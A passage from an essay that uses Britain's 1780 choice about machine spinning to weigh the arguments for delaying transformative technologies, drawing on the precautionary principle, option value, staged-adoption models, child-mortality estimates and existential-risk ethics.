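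Buchak thinks that reasonable people may differ in how cautious they are, and that someone who decides for others without knowing their attitude to risk should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. This rule applies to the adviser, since nobody had asked the spinners how much risk they would accept. But giving extra weight to the worst outcomes need not favour delay. If the worst outcome was a failed harvest in a country without the work the mills brought, a very cautious adviser would have wanted the mills sooner.

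*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two grounds for such pessimism. People may lack definite probabilities, as in Gardiner's cases, or they may know the probabilities and still care more about the bad outcomes. Neither ground is strictly necessary for caution. Reducing Suffering's *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values* (2005) rejects the popular form of the principle in favour of ordinary expected values, and still concludes that novel and transformative technologies call for great caution.

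### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel uses the modest idea behind the Rio wording to limit which decision rules a government may adopt. If a rule gives no answer until scientists agree, a government should not use it for serious threats. He also requires precautions to be proportional, meaning consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it does not also count against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions. To apply the principle, a government first decides what harm it wants to prevent, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

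The adviser might decide that no large group of workers should lose its living, and begin with the lowest standard of evidence, under which the mere possibility of that harm is enough to forbid an action. Machine spinning might ruin the hand spinners, so he should forbid it. But a ban might ruin the people who already work the machines and the weavers who rely on their yarn, so the same standard counts against the ban. He therefore has to require more evidence of harm.

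Suppose he now requires an obvious mechanism and some actual cases before a threat counts. The threat to hand spinners meets this standard, because one jenny did the work of several women and Lancashire had already felt the effects. But the ban's threat to existing machine workers and weavers also meets it, if there are enough of them to count as a large group, and that weighs against the ban. A halt to new mills that left existing machines alone would do better, because it would take nobody's present job and the claim that it would ruin people later was still speculative.

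The adviser must then look for the mildest precaution that would protect the spinners, comparing a twenty-year halt with a levy on mill-spun yarn to pay for poor relief, or with a limit on the size of machines. The rioters of 1779 tried to impose a size limit themselves. They spared jennies with up to about twenty spindles, which a family could use at home, and broke the bigger ones. If relief or a size limit would have protected the spinners nearly as well as a halt, Steel's adviser would recommend it. The argument for delay would then fail at its last premise, that nothing milder would have protected them.

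Sunstein would say that a principle amended in this way is hardly distinctive, since it amounts to weighing the dangers on each side. Steel replies that cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, and that governments often use their absence as a reason to do nothing. In past regulation, he also found many long and harmful delays in responding to threats, while most of the supposed overreactions, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin, were mild or never happened. This is good evidence for more caution about single products. It is weaker evidence about machine spinning, because giving up a sweetener doesn't keep a country poor.

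### Limiting the principle to ruin

Some defenders keep the strong version but restrict it to rare cases. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply it only to irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system, such as human extinction. They would require whoever proposes an action in those cases to show with near-certainty that it is safe, and they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local and limited harms.

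Taleb and colleagues argue mainly that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin once will probably survive, but taking it 10,000 times brings a 63 per cent chance of ruin, and taking it 50,000 times brings a chance of over 99 per cent. People can rebuild after ordinary losses but not after extinction. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit could justify even a tiny chance of it.

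The argument from infinite harm is the weaker of the two because it is open to Sunstein's objection. Delay also has some tiny chance of ending in extinction, perhaps by leaving people without the means to stop a plague. If every option has infinite expected harm, nobody can compare them. To avoid this, one has to ignore remote possibilities and ask whether the harm could credibly spread everywhere. Taleb and colleagues ask this and conclude that small-scale nuclear power poses only local dangers, while genetically modified crops could spread beyond control. Many biologists would dispute the second judgement, so the narrower rule still leaves much room for disagreement.

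This version of the principle does very little to help the adviser decide. Spinning machines harmed people as far away as Bengal through trade, but they did not threaten to end any society permanently, so he should weigh harms and benefits in the usual way.

The later burning of coal is a harder case because it affects the whole atmosphere. Taleb and colleagues argue that harm to a fragile system grows faster than the dose, so small amounts of pollution do not justify applying the principle, but large amounts may. On that reasoning, strict limits on coal became justified long after 1780, once its use had grown enormously.

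Rupert Read, one of the co-authors, draws a much broader conclusion in *Is "longtermism" the cure or the sickness?*, where he suggests that the wisest course might be to deliberately reduce humanity's technological power and return to small farms. England in 1780 was closer to that than any rich country is now, and its infant deaths show how much would depend on which technologies people kept.

### Whether the status quo is safe

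Critics also object that the principle treats existing conditions as safe and only new things as dangerous. Sunstein attributes this to psychology. People dislike losses much more than they like equal gains, so a death that a machine causes troubles them more than one it would have prevented. They worry less about familiar dangers than unfamiliar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger, and many believe that nature is basically benign. An adviser who had grown up among infant deaths might not have thought of them as a risk.

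The status quo is not always clear, either. Lancashire already had many jennies at work in 1780, so a ban would itself have been a change. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) builds on this idea and argues for a general rule that lawmakers should resist writing special laws for new technologies and rely on existing law, because they understand those technologies so poorly. That rule would have left the hand spinners without a remedy, because English law gave no claim to people who lost their trade to a cheaper competitor.

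The best reply to the objection is that old practices are better understood, whether or not they are good. Taleb and colleagues make this point about nature, whose long record leaves less room for unpleasant surprises. People had spun by hand for thousands of years without causing a society to collapse. The work was tedious and poorly paid, but it was unlikely to cause an unforeseen catastrophe, and nobody could be as confident about the mills.

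This reply gives the adviser a reason to worry about surprises, but not yet a reason to delay. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) sets out what else he would need, by giving a weight, m, to outcomes nobody has thought of. Suppose the new option is better by A on the outcomes people have thought of, and the old one is better by at least d on the rest. Precaution is right when m × d is greater than A. If machines look 3 units better and the adviser gives the unknown a weight of 0.1, surprises would have to favour hand spinning by more than 30 units to justify delay.

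The third premise of the argument for delay is therefore justified only if there is reason to expect the surprises to be bad enough to outweigh the known advantages. Neither uncertainty alone nor the long-run record of industrialisation provides such a reason.

A good record is also reassuring only while the conditions that produced it last, and population growth was already changing them. The adviser could hardly have known this, because Britain held no census until 1801. In 1780 the philosopher Richard Price published an essay arguing that the population had fallen by about a quarter since the revolution of 1688. An adviser who believed Price would have thought hand spinning a much safer choice than it was.

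## When waiting is worth it

Two critics soon challenged Richard Price's mistake about population. In 1781 William Wales and John Howlett used parish registers to argue that the population was growing, and the census of 1801 supported them. A minister who had put off his decision about machine spinning would have made it with better information. The fourth premise of the argument for delay, that waiting would have reduced the harms, relies partly on such gains in information.

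### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers published in 1974 explain why a permanent choice calls for extra caution when people expect to know more later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studied projects that damage the environment. A simple cost-benefit sum replaces every uncertain quantity with its expected value and compares the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. They overlook that they could still build the road after waiting but could not get the forest back after cutting it down.

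Suppose a technology will turn out to be worth +100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3, and nobody can undo its adoption. Adopting it now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 on average, which is better than never adopting it. Now suppose the government waits one period, and gains and losses a period later count for 0.9 as much. If it learns in the meantime whether the technology is good, it will adopt the technology only in that case, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63 on average. If it learns nothing, it will adopt the technology anyway, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5.

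If q is the chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 22.5 + 40.5q, which is more than the 25 from adopting at once when q is above about 6 per cent. The threshold is low because waiting loses only 2.5 if it fails to reveal the truth and gains 38 if it succeeds. The same threshold applies to an imperfect investigation, as long as it raises no false alarms. Even if investigators detected only one bad technology in ten, waiting would be worth 26.55.

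A longer wait needs a better chance of learning the truth. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, benefits that arrive ten years later count for about 68 per cent as much. A ten-year wait would then be worthwhile only if that chance were above about 27 per cent.

Quasi-option value is the gain from learning, given that the government waits. In the example, it is 63 − 22.5 = 40.5. In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) distinguishes it from the option value that investors use, which is the gain from being able to wait and learn instead of having to choose between acting now and never acting. In the example, that is 63 − 25 = 38.

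Quasi-option value can never be negative, but it does not always justify waiting. The economist A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that it could be negative, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) replied in *Quasi-Option Value* that he had confused it with the overall advantage of waiting. If the technology in the example also earned 40 during the waiting period, adopting it now would be worth 65 and waiting would be worth 63, even though learning would still be worth 40.5.

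The 1974 result strictly covers only all-or-nothing choices and benefits proportional to the size of a project. Later economists described more complicated cases in which it seemed to fail. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that real exceptions are rare and probably unimportant in practice. The value of waiting may still be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which waiting for information mattered much less than how much the forests were worth.

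### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting is less attractive if people can correct a mistake. Suppose the government could stop the bad outcome at a total cost of 20 instead of losing 150. Adopting now would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, which is slightly better than waiting even if the government were certain to learn the truth.

| Choice | Value if adoption is permanent | Value if stopping a bad outcome costs 20 |
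|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 25 | 64 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 63 | 63 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 22.5 | 57.6 |

If stopping meant a loss of more than about 23, waiting to learn the truth would be better again. The figure of 20 also depends on people noticing the harm quickly and then acting, but Britain was very slow to act on coal smoke.

So far the example has assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is called learning by waiting. In other cases people learn about a technology only by using it, which is called learning by doing. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of an oil company that has to drill wells to find out whether an offshore field is worth developing. But a biologist can study the medicinal plants in a valley without anyone building there. Fisher and Hanemann think people can usually investigate environmental harms through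 separate research like the biologist's.

If people can learn only by using the technology, a complete pause is worth just 22.5. But the government could try the technology in part of the country first. Suppose a tenth of the country adopts it now, permanently, and everyone else learns from this whether it is good or bad. The trial is worth 2.5, and the postponed decision for the other nine tenths is worth 0.9 × 63 = 56.7, for a total of 59.2. If the technology is bad, the country loses 15 instead of 150.

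This calculation depends on how much people can learn from a small trial, which Fisher and Hanemann argue also determines the practical lesson of learning by doing. If a trial in a tenth of the country would reveal almost everything, there is no reason to risk more, but a trial of that size is useless if the harm appears only at full scale.

### How fast a society should adopt

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies learning by waiting to a whole economy, with AI as the main example. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster that would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. A sector should switch when the immediate gain in output exceeds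 the expected loss from a disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that sectors should adopt a new technology one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption should usually be slow at first and speed up later. In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the possible damage grows with productivity.

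These long periods depend heavily on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies are equally productive in the first year. Waiting therefore sacrifices no output at first, and in the slower-growing case no sector switches for about 18 years. If the new technology were twice as productive from the first year, about a quarter of the sectors would switch immediately under their formula, and all of them within about 23 years. One jenny did the work of several women from the start, so even the shorter period may be too long for spinning.

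The damage from industrial machines also probably did not grow in proportion to their productivity. Better steam engines burned far less coal for the same work, so the smoke from each unit of output fell. Total smoke rose because people used many more engines. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason for faster adoption when a sector's possible damage is smaller than its output.

In this model, private firms would switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on use. Where regulators can't set a separate tax for each sector, they could bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely. Acemoglu and Lensman note that early use might help people learn about misuse, but leave this possibility to later research.

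Gans (2024) models that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In the first of the model's two periods, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology. Suppose that full use brings benefits of 100 a period, that a harmful technology also does damage of 250 a period, and that the chance of harm is 50 per cent. Full use in the first period loses 25 on average but reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, people will use it again in the second period, which adds 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45 after discounting. The expected total is 20, so a government that could undo adoption should go ahead despite the expected initial loss. Going ahead is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 56 per cent. Without learning, the limit would be 40 per cent.

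When adoption is permanent and the whole economy adopts at once, people learn whether the technology is harmful too late to act on it. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, and x as the share of the economy that adopts in the first period, the expected total is 25(x + 0.9) + 40.5x(1 − x). This is highest when x is about 0.81, so even an optimistic government should begin with less than full adoption. A government that put the chance of harm at 42 per cent would reject the technology if it could learn nothing, but in this model it should try the technology at about 46 per cent of full scale.

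Gans compares each case with one in which nobody learns anything:

| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, often faster if pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Adopt more slowly if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Gans calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and explains that it reveals direct effects better than effects that depend on how people respond. An engineer can test a boiler in a workshop, but not how a county will rearrange its work and housing around a thousand boilers. In his opinion piece *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers small experiments to a pause and recommends reforms that would make adoption easier to reverse. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a similar policy in two stages. A regulator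 first decides whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a restricted trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A mill owner or an AI company usually knows more about its technology than the government does, and has less reason to care about harm to other people. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies how a regulator should deal with such a firm when people learn by waiting and by doing. The firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale it back. The regulator can use taxes or limits, but doesn't know what the firm has learned privately or exactly what it wants.

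Koh and Sanguanmoo propose capping how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own evidence, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other combination of taxes and limits guarantees society a better outcome in the worst case.

The proof starts with a firm that has no private knowledge. In that case, the regulator can't do better than to control the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee society more than that. If the firm does have private knowledge, it may choose to stay below the cap. But the firm is keener than society to scale up, so any reason strong enough to make the firm hold back is strong enough for society too. Society therefore does at least as well, on average, as it would with the regulator in charge.

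Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a regulator would have no reason to abandon the cap later. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the cap is the only policy that has this property and also gives the same guarantee, whatever the firm privately knows and whatever it prefers.

"Worst case" here covers whatever the firm might know or want, but not every way the technology might turn out. The regulator must already have a probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of the damage at each scale. If these are badly wrong, the cap will be too. The theorem also does not imply that the cap should be low, since a regulator with reassuring evidence might set it too high to slow anyone down.

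The result depends on the firm being too eager. A firm that bears the losses while its customers get most of the benefits may instead be too cautious, and a cap would not encourage it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can enforce the cap, but they don't say who should set it or how to monitor it. A minister in 1780 would have had to answer both questions before he could apply the theorem.

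### What was irreversible about industrialisation

Mill owners could scrap a machine quickly, but many of the machines' effects were harder to undo. The harms also differed in how people could have discovered them.

| Harm | Could people undo it? | How could people have learned of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners losing their work | The trade would not return, but relief could replace some income | By watching the first mills |
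| Overwork and fever among mill children | They could change the hours, but not restore lost health | By inspecting a single mill |
| Coal smoke | They could clean the air, over decades | By studying London, before there were factories |
| The growth of cotton slavery | They could free the survivors | By watching how planters and legislators responded to demand |
| Warming | They could cut emissions, but the carbon stays for centuries | Through physics that nobody had in 1780 |

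Many of these practices could be stopped, but the harm they had already done couldn't be undone. By the time Parliament shortened children's working day, for example, many children had already worked long hours for years. The loss from a mistake that is later stopped, which the worked example fixes at 20, therefore grows with every year that people take to notice the harm and act, and for cotton slavery it was enormous.

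Britain also came to depend on industry to support its growing population. By 1850 the country could regulate its mills, but it could not have gone back to spinning by hand without terrible hardship. This gave a cautious minister a reason to look carefully before the mills spread, but a weaker one than it seems, because most of the population growth would probably have happened anyway.

### Ten years without factories

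Suppose Britain had closed its few spinning mills in 1780 and allowed no more for ten years. Investigators could still have learned a good deal about the society the machines would enter. They could have counted the hand spinners and found out how much each family relied on income from spinning. They could also have studied coal smoke, since London already had plenty of it. As early as 1662, the London merchant John Graunt had used the city's published lists of deaths to argue that London was unhealthy, and he partly blamed coal.

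The investigators could not have discovered where the displaced spinners and their children would find work. Much of that work was in handloom weaving, which boomed only because machines made yarn cheap. With no machines running in 1785, the investigators would have found no sign of the boom or the collapse that followed. They would have found no sign of the growth of cotton slavery either, because the demand behind it did not yet exist.

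In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a period without a disaster is evidence that a technology is safe only if the disaster could have happened during that period. With their figures, ten years without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20 per cent to about 13. If the disaster would take a century on average to appear, the chance falls only to about 18 per cent. Ten years without a disaster would have been no evidence that mills were safe if no mills had been open.

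Warming would have been even harder to discover. Arrhenius's calculation of 1896 relied on measurements of heat radiation from the moon, which the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made with an instrument he invented around 1880. Discovering the problem would have required a pause of more than a century, which might also have delayed the instruments. As the OECD chapter explains, delay gains nothing when people cannot learn what they need to know in the meantime. The chance of discovering warming during a ten-year pause was close to zero, far below the 27 per cent needed to justify the pause in the worked example.

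The history of steam also suggests that extra time helps little unless someone uses it to investigate. Steam took longer to spread than the 40 to 60 years that Acemoglu and Lensman calculate for cautious adoption, yet Britain did little in that time to find out what large-scale coal burning would do to its towns.

### Town by town

People would have learned more from a slower spread than from a complete pause, because they would have had mills to observe. In 1784, when the industry was still small, local magistrates asked Thomas Percival and other Manchester doctors to investigate a fever at a cotton mill in Radcliffe. The doctors could not tell whether the fever had started there, but they concluded that confinement and long hours were injuring the young workers. They recommended longer breaks and an earlier finish, above all for children under fourteen. After this one investigation, the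 magistrates agreed not to send parish apprentices to mills that worked children at night.

If the government had allowed mills in only a few towns until such inquiries were complete, it could have required shorter hours in every mill built later. It could also have compared crowding, wages and infant deaths in those towns with those in similar towns still waiting for mills. This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, which the regulator raises or holds depending on what it learns from the first users.

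The comparison would have worked only for harms that stayed local. A mill in Manchester sold its yarn all over the country, so hand spinners in a town without mills could lose their work too. Spinners in the waiting towns would have looked almost as badly off as those in the mill towns, so an investigator might have concluded that mills did them no harm. A few mills might also have bought too little cotton to affect slavery in America. The answer to Fisher and Hanemann's question about the size of a trial therefore depends on the harm. One mill was enough to reveal the danger to children, but a trial might have had to be nearly as large as the whole industry to reveal the effect on slavery.

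Industry spread unevenly, but later towns benefited little from the experience of the first ones. Manchester was notoriously crowded decades before many other places industrialised, yet life expectancy in large provincial towns barely rose between the 1810s and the 1860s. Builders and town governments could see the problem but had little reason to pay for a solution. Staging the spread of industry would have reduced these harms only if someone had been able to stop the next town from industrialising until it had drains.

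### Whether people could have used the time

Michael_PJ has good reason to doubt that people in the eighteenth century could have used whatever they learned by waiting. England and Wales had no national register of deaths until 1837, and doctors did not know that germs cause disease. Most blamed foul air. An official who wanted to know whether mill towns were killing children would have had to collect parish records himself, many of which left out religious dissenters.

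But people of the time could make useful comparisons without modern statistics or medicine. In the 1720s James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society, collected reports from across the country and showed that inoculation against smallpox killed far fewer patients than the disease did. The naval surgeon James Lind tested remedies for scurvy on twelve sailors in 1747 and found that oranges and lemons worked best. Percival's doctors gave sound advice about children's working hours without knowing what caused the fever.

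Some of the statistics were also missing by choice. The House of Commons passed a census bill in 1753, but critics attacked it as a threat to English liberty, and it failed in the House of Lords. A government that paused the mills to learn could have begun counting people and deaths at once. But what it learned might not have affected policy within a ten-year pause. The navy did not issue lemon juice regularly until 1795, almost fifty years after Lind's result.

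A later pause would have taught people more. By 1840 registrars were recording deaths across the country, and investigators had hundreds of mills to compare. But the harms were already severe by then. Handloom weavers' pay had collapsed, and American slaveholders held almost 2.5 million people. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, weighs a similar choice for AI, where safety research may become more productive later but a late pause leaves earlier dangers in place.

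## What delay costs

Even if waiting would have reduced the harms of industrialisation, the argument for delay also requires its fifth premise, that this reduction was worth more than the benefits postponed. The loss from postponing them depends on how long the effects of a delay last. After a ten-year halt, Britain might have stayed ten years behind for good, or it might have made up the lost time within a generation.

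### Falling behind for good or catching up

Suppose income per person grows by 1 per cent a year, and a halt makes every later advance arrive ten years late. In every later year, people then have the income they would otherwise have had ten years earlier. Ten years of growth at 1 per cent multiplies income by 1.105, so their income is about 9.5 per cent lower than it would have been. At 2 per cent growth, it is about 18 per cent lower.

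The loss is much smaller if income later catches up. Suppose growth stops for ten years and then runs at about twice its usual rate for the next ten. Income is then back where it would have been without the pause, and the loss ends. The totals below add up each year's loss as a share of that year's income.

| | Growth of 1% a year | Growth of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ten-year shift: loss in each later year | 9.5% | 18% |
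| Permanent ten-year shift: total loss over a century | About 9 years' income | About 17 years' income |
| Halt, then catching up in ten years: total loss | About 1 year's income | About 2 years' income |

A country that falls behind while others advance can copy the leaders. Germany industrialised decades after Britain, yet by 1900 it was making more steel than Britain. But Britain was the leader in 1780, so if it had stopped inventing, it would have had few advances to copy later. Britain could have recovered more easily from a halt to mill-building alone, because inventors could have kept designing machines for later use, though they would have missed the improvements that come from running machines every day.

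*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) models a one-year halt to all science. In the model, income per person is about 0.25 per cent lower in all later years. Health stays only about seven months behind, because Clancy attributes just over half of the gains in life expectancy to science.

A ten-year delay would have lowered British output per person by only 3 or 4 per cent in the decades before 1830, because it grew slowly until then. The 18 per cent loss would have fallen on later generations, whose economies grew faster.

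### Child deaths

If a delay had also held back medicine and sanitation, more people would have died. According to Statista's *Child mortality rate (under five years old) in the United Kingdom*, 329 of every 1,000 children born in 1800 died before age five, compared with 4 of every 1,000 in 2020.

If this whole decline had come ten years later, then by 2020 children would have lived through ten more years at the old death rate and ten fewer at the new one. The years of decline cancel out because the death rates in them are the same in both cases. If births are steady, the extra deaths therefore equal ten years' births multiplied by the fall in the death rate. The General Register Office recorded 890,722 births in England and Wales in 1883. Ten years at that level makes 8.9 million births, and at 325 extra deaths per 1,000 births, about 2.9 million more children would have died.

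The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- The death rate for the United Kingdom also applies to England and Wales.
- Births stay at their 1883 level. In fact they were lower in 1800, and they fell below 600,000 in 1933. At 600,000 a year, the estimate drops to about 2 million deaths.
- The delay changes the date of the decline, but not its course or the number of births.
- The whole decline depends on the technologies that the government delayed.

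The last assumption is the weakest. Our World in Data's *How child mortality has declined in the last two centuries* (2018) attributes the improvement in rich countries to better living standards, medical knowledge, nutrition, water and sanitation. Some of these depended on industry much more than others. Vaccination did not need factories, and much of germ theory came from France and Germany. Clancy attributes 56 per cent of health gains to science. If only that share of the decline had come late, the estimate would fall from 2.9 million deaths to about 1.6 million.

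Income also matters less for child survival than it used to. Big Think reports that a century ago countries needed an income of more than $8,000 a head to bring child mortality below 10 per cent. By 2015, Kenya had brought it down to about 5 per cent on a lower income. A country that grows rich late can therefore still save many of its children if medical knowledge reaches it in time.

Catching up would have made an even bigger difference. Most of the decline in British child mortality came in the first half of the twentieth century. If Britain had fallen ten years behind in 1780 but caught up by 1900, few children would have died because medicine came late.

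The same method gives a far larger figure for the world. Our World in Data puts global child mortality at about 43 per cent in 1800, 22.5 per cent in 1950 and 4.5 per cent in 2015. The birth estimates in PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* average about 55 million a year from 1800 to 1950 and 121 million a year from 1950 to 2000. Delaying the fall in child mortality by ten years would have meant about 330 million more deaths, roughly two-thirds of them after 1950. This is close to an upper limit, since it assumes that every country's progress depended on when Britain industrialised and that no country would have caught up. India cut child mortality from one in four to one in twenty between 1950 and 2015, so countries could probably have made up much of the lost time.

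Even a small part of that total would be a very large loss. To justify that loss, a delay would have had to prevent something on the scale of American cotton slavery, and prevent it entirely, since postponing it would only have shifted the harm to later victims.

### People alive in 1780 and people born later

None of the children counted in these estimates was alive in 1780. People who were alive then gained little from industrialisation, and it left many of them worse off.

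Delay could still have hurt workers, since Crafts and Mills's estimates imply that ten years of population growth at the old pace of progress would have cut real wages by 5 to 20 per cent. A hand spinner might have accepted the lower wage to keep her work, but a building labourer had no such reason to accept it.

Ethicists disagree about whether the later gains count at all. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to particular people, usually those already alive. An impersonal view counts all value, whoever enjoys it, so the descendants' gains far outweigh almost anything that happened to the first generation.

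On a person-affecting view, the descendants do not count, because delaying industrialisation, like building the new mill in Lenman's argument, changes who is born. With a delay, an almost entirely different set of people would have been alive by 1920. A woman who was actually born in Leeds that year would not have been made poorer, because she would never have existed. Whoever lived instead of her could not complain either, since without the delay that person would not have existed.

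The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem. In *Astronomical Waste*, a paper on what is lost by delaying technology, Bostrom (2003) concludes that an act that significantly affects the future typically makes no future person better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, which may become people whose lives the act affects.

The non-identity problem also removes many complaints against industry. A man who breathed coal smoke in Manchester in 1890 would not have existed if the mills had come later. If his life was worth living, the decision to build them in 1780 did not leave him worse off overall. A minister who took a strictly person-affecting view, counting only benefits and harms to people who would exist whatever he decided, would therefore have ignored both the children whom medicine later saved and nearly everyone whom a warmer climate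 would hurt.

Few people can accept that a delay isn't bad just because different people would be born. A history in which a third of children die seems worse than one in which almost none do, even if they are different children. Parfit suggested that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. On this view, a delay can be bad even if no one can complain of being made worse off. But a delay would also have changed how many people lived, and there is no agreed way to compare populations of different sizes.

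### A delay compared with billions of years

Bostrom (2003) supposes that people could eventually settle the local supercluster of galaxies, which has about 10 trillion stars, and that each star could support 10 billion people. On these figures, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion possible lives, which looks like an overwhelming argument for speed if we take an impersonal view.

Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than avoiding delay, because the loss would be far greater. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, it would lose 1 per cent of its future to a delay of 10 million years. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of at least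 that length.

By the same calculation, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than one in 100 million. This assumes that distant welfare counts as much as present welfare. If the value of welfare instead shrinks by 1 per cent for each year that people have to wait for it, the whole future is worth only about 100 years of welfare at the present level, and cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about a year.

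Bostrom's argument makes the fifth premise easy to satisfy only if delay lowers existential risk. By the same reasoning, postponing the mills would have been a mistake if it had raised that risk by one in 100 million. Nobody can tell whether developing nuclear weapons at a different time, for example, would have raised or lowered the risk, let alone estimate the change to within one part in 100 million.

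### Whether progress brings the end closer

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if all progress, in morals and institutions as well as science and wealth, came a year early. Welfare has been rising, so people would be better off in nearly every year. Economists usually stop there, but Ord points out that humanity will end one day, and that the value of faster progress depends on what determines when that happens.

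The date of humanity's end might be fixed, for instance by an asteroid or the death of the sun. Speeding up progress by a year would then replace a year at today's level of progress with an extra year at the final, higher level. But the date might also depend on progress. If some future invention is bound to destroy everyone soon after its discovery, reaching it a year early brings extinction a year early, and people lose a year at today's level and gain nothing in return.

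A delay can lower or raise total welfare, depending on whether it also postpones humanity's end. Suppose welfare is 1 in the first decade and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the next four, after which humanity ends. The total is 15. A delay repeats the first decade. If the end date is fixed, welfare by decade is 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the total falls to 11. If the end date depends on progress, the end also comes a decade later, so people still get the final decade and the total rises to 16.

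Ord argues that historical evidence cannot settle whether faster progress is good overall. He does not conclude that it is bad, or estimate which kind of end is more likely. Records of wages and child deaths show that welfare has risen since 1780, but they would look the same whether or not industrialisation had also brought extinction closer. The estimate of 2.9 million deaths has the same limit, because it compares the two histories only up to 2020. If a delay had also postponed humanity's end, people would have had ten more years of modern life before that end, which the estimate leaves out.

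Even with this uncertainty, delay needs much better than even odds to be worthwhile in the example. It gains 1 if the end moves and loses 4 if the end is fixed, so the chance that the end moves must be above 80 per cent. If the last decade were worth 100 instead of 5, the chance would have to be above 99 per cent. In Ord's model, anyone who expects life to become much better should therefore favour speed, unless they are nearly sure that progress sets the date of the end.

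The blogger irrationalitycommunity reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*. A civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, before spreading far, so most of the value lies in futures with a fixed end. The blogger concedes that self-destruction might be so much more likely that its likelihood outweighs the difference in value.

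Faster progress might even postpone the end of humanity. Clancy's article on dangerous technologies describes a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner in which growth makes the world more dangerous but richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth can then shorten the period when people can destroy themselves but are not yet willing to pay for protection. Ord would welcome this argument if someone could establish it, but he notes that natural threats to humanity are small and that progress seems to be adding larger ones.

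### A year without science

Clancy's study of science quantifies this kind of trade-off for the danger that biology will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. In the model, a one-year halt to science delays the start of the dangerous period by a year, but people lose a year's worth of discoveries.

In a simple version of the model, a parent cares equally about a child and a grandchild. Let d be the chance of dying in an extra year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so an extra year of science means an expected loss of 2d lifetimes. Only the grandchild benefits, because discoveries take a long time to spread. Clancy estimates that the grandchild's lifetime welfare rises by 0.125 per cent from higher income and 0.261 per cent from better health. Science is worth continuing if 2d is less than the sum of these gains, so d must be below about 0.19 per cent. A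 fuller model lowers the limit to about 0.13 per cent. For comparison, Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021.

Clancy takes forecasts of the danger from a tournament between biosecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of dying | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
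| Yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| A pause is better if the long-run future is worth more than | About 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare | About 95 to 470 years of present welfare |

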